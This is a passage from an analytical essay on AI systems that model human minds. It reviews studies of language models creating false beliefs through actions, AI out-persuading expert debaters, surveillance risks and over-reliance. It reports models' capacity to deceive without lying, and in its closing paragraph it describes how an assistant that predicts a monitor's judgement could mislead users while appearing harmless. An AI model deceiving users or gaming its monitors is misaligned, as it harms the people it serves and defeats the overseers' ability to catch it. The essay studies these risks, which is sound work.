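They don't consider their case decisive. They conclude that developers should either model people very well or not at all, and they ask for more practical research on the second option. The second option is nearly unworkable for a personal assistant, because without a model of its user it cannot distinguish a contented smoker from one who wants to quit.

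### Models that are already there

Kumar and Garrabrant expected that training a system on human text and video would make it more likely to develop models of people. Nearly all general assistants now start with such training, so defenders of the cognitive approach can reply that it is too late to keep human models out and that developers should make those models explicit instead. Collins and colleagues point out that people can inspect and edit the parts of a probabilistic program, even one that software has learned from data. In the animation program, a reviewer could find and question the line of the objective that refers to what the viewer will believe, but a language model has no such line.

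Adding an explicit model of the user to a language model doesn't remove the implicit one. The explicit model might correctly record that a user wants to save money, while the language model describes an expensive option in words that make it hard to refuse. Being able to inspect the explicit model also protects users only if the inspector is on their side. A company that reads in its own system that a customer feels lonely in the evenings may use this to choose when to advertise.

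Reading the model also does not make the review of its outputs independent. If the system can predict what reviewers will approve, their approval is still weak evidence of quality. The reply applies only to systems that need to understand human language. Developers could still train a program to design computer chips without any text about people.

### Creating false beliefs without saying anything

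Even if today's language models contain a readable model of people, they may not be able to deliberately change beliefs. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* with a game in which the player must give characters particular beliefs without talking to them. The player can only move people and objects between rooms, put things in containers, or change an object's settings.

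One task is to make Olivia believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The player takes Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sends Olivia to the cafeteria, then moves the laptop. Harder tasks involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or up to three such goals at once.

Slater and colleagues gave 600 tasks to six language models, and 40 people completed 15 each. The people used a click-and-drag version and had first passed two practice tasks. The table leaves out two older, smaller models that almost never succeeded in creating a false belief.

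| Player | True beliefs created | False beliefs created |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| People | 89.4% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 33.6% |

Slater and colleagues call it a positive sign that every player was better at creating true beliefs than false ones. But the strongest model had the smallest gap in the table, 8 points compared with about 35 for people, so this reassurance may disappear as models improve. GPT-5 was also about as good at creating false beliefs as at answering questions about them, so at least in these tasks, it could use its model of other minds to choose actions.

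None of the models had an explicit theory of mind added to it, and we can't tell from the results how they solved the tasks. Their success varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a wedding reception, than people's did, so they may have relied partly on familiar associations instead of a general understanding of belief. The game was also easy in one respect, because the characters always went where the player sent them. The researchers told the models which beliefs to create, so the study measured their ability to create them, not whether they would choose to deceive anyone.

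### Out-persuading experts

Persuading real people is harder, since they can argue back. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a human or an AI persuader. A control group chatted about something non-political.

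The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and did about eight hours of paid preparation. Other persuaders were professional fundraisers or the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

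| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

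In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

These systems were built without an explicit theory of mind. For the policy conversations, the researchers instructed the AI to persuade by providing information. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive. Human persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, open questions or their partner's values did no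 better than those who said they had relied on facts.

This is good evidence that the AI's lead depended on writing more and faster, and fairly good evidence that the number of claims was the reason. It doesn't rule out that the AI implicitly modelled the listener to some extent. With the limit in place, people also felt less understood, although their ratings of the arguments fell more. An AI system with an accurate model of one person's beliefs might need fewer claims, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test such a system.

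Persuading people with facts isn't necessarily manipulation and can leave them better informed. But people in these experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that how accurate the systems are will depend mostly on the people who train, instruct and oversee them.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. A single conversation may therefore matter little in the long run, but many people now talk to an assistant every day. The participants were also paid to chat with a stranger for about 14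 minutes, and few people would talk to a political campaign for that long.

### Surveillance, autonomy and over-reliance

A system can also do harm just by drawing inferences about people. In the paper that introduced SIPS, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought governments, militaries and the security industry would very likely use mature versions of such technology for surveillance or manipulation. They were especially worried about software that infers "suspicious intent", because police already disproportionately stop and imprison people from marginalised groups.

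Even an accurate system could cause this harm. Suppose one in 10,000 people in a railway station plans to steal luggage, and the system flags 90 per cent of thieves and 1 per cent of everyone else. Out of 100,000 people, it flags nine thieves and about 1,000 innocent travellers. If developers also take the prior probability of theft from arrest records, and police have stopped one group twice as often for the same behaviour, the system may double its estimate of the odds of theft for everyone in that group. Police then stop more people from that group, which adds to the records.

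Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that a helpful assistant can reduce people's autonomy. For example, it may interrupt someone who is taking the long way home for pleasure because it mistakes the route for a poor plan. They ask developers to make sure people have willingly agreed to be helped. This is sensible, but agreeing to get help with the shopping is different from agreeing to let a company infer which temptations a shopper can't resist.

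Collins and colleagues add that people may rely on a thought partner so much that they fail to develop their own critical thinking. They mention cognitive forcing functions as one safeguard, which make users think before they accept an answer. A medical program, for example, could ask a doctor for a diagnosis before showing its own. They also suggest telling users how much they are relying on the system, and sending some cases to a person when a doctor is overloaded or accepts the system's advice too readily. They expect systems that track their own uncertainty to make fewer overconfident mistakes.

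These measures address accidental harm better than deliberate misuse, since an owner who profits from manipulation has no reason to adopt them. Collins and colleagues recognise this problem and ask whether a system that seems aligned with its users really serves more powerful interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues urge researchers to consider which institutions will probably use their work, and whether the results will be just. Neither paper offers a technical way to stop an owner from misusing a model of people.

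Requiring assistants to tell the truth would help, but it would not protect Olivia, who ends up with a false belief about the laptop although nobody has lied to her. To catch this kind of deception, a monitor would have to predict what she will believe and compare it with the facts, which requires a model of her. An explicit model of users could therefore also help to protect them. But if an assistant can predict the monitor's judgement, it may find actions that mislead the user and still look harmless to the monitor. Kumar and Garrabrant described the same problem with human reviewers.
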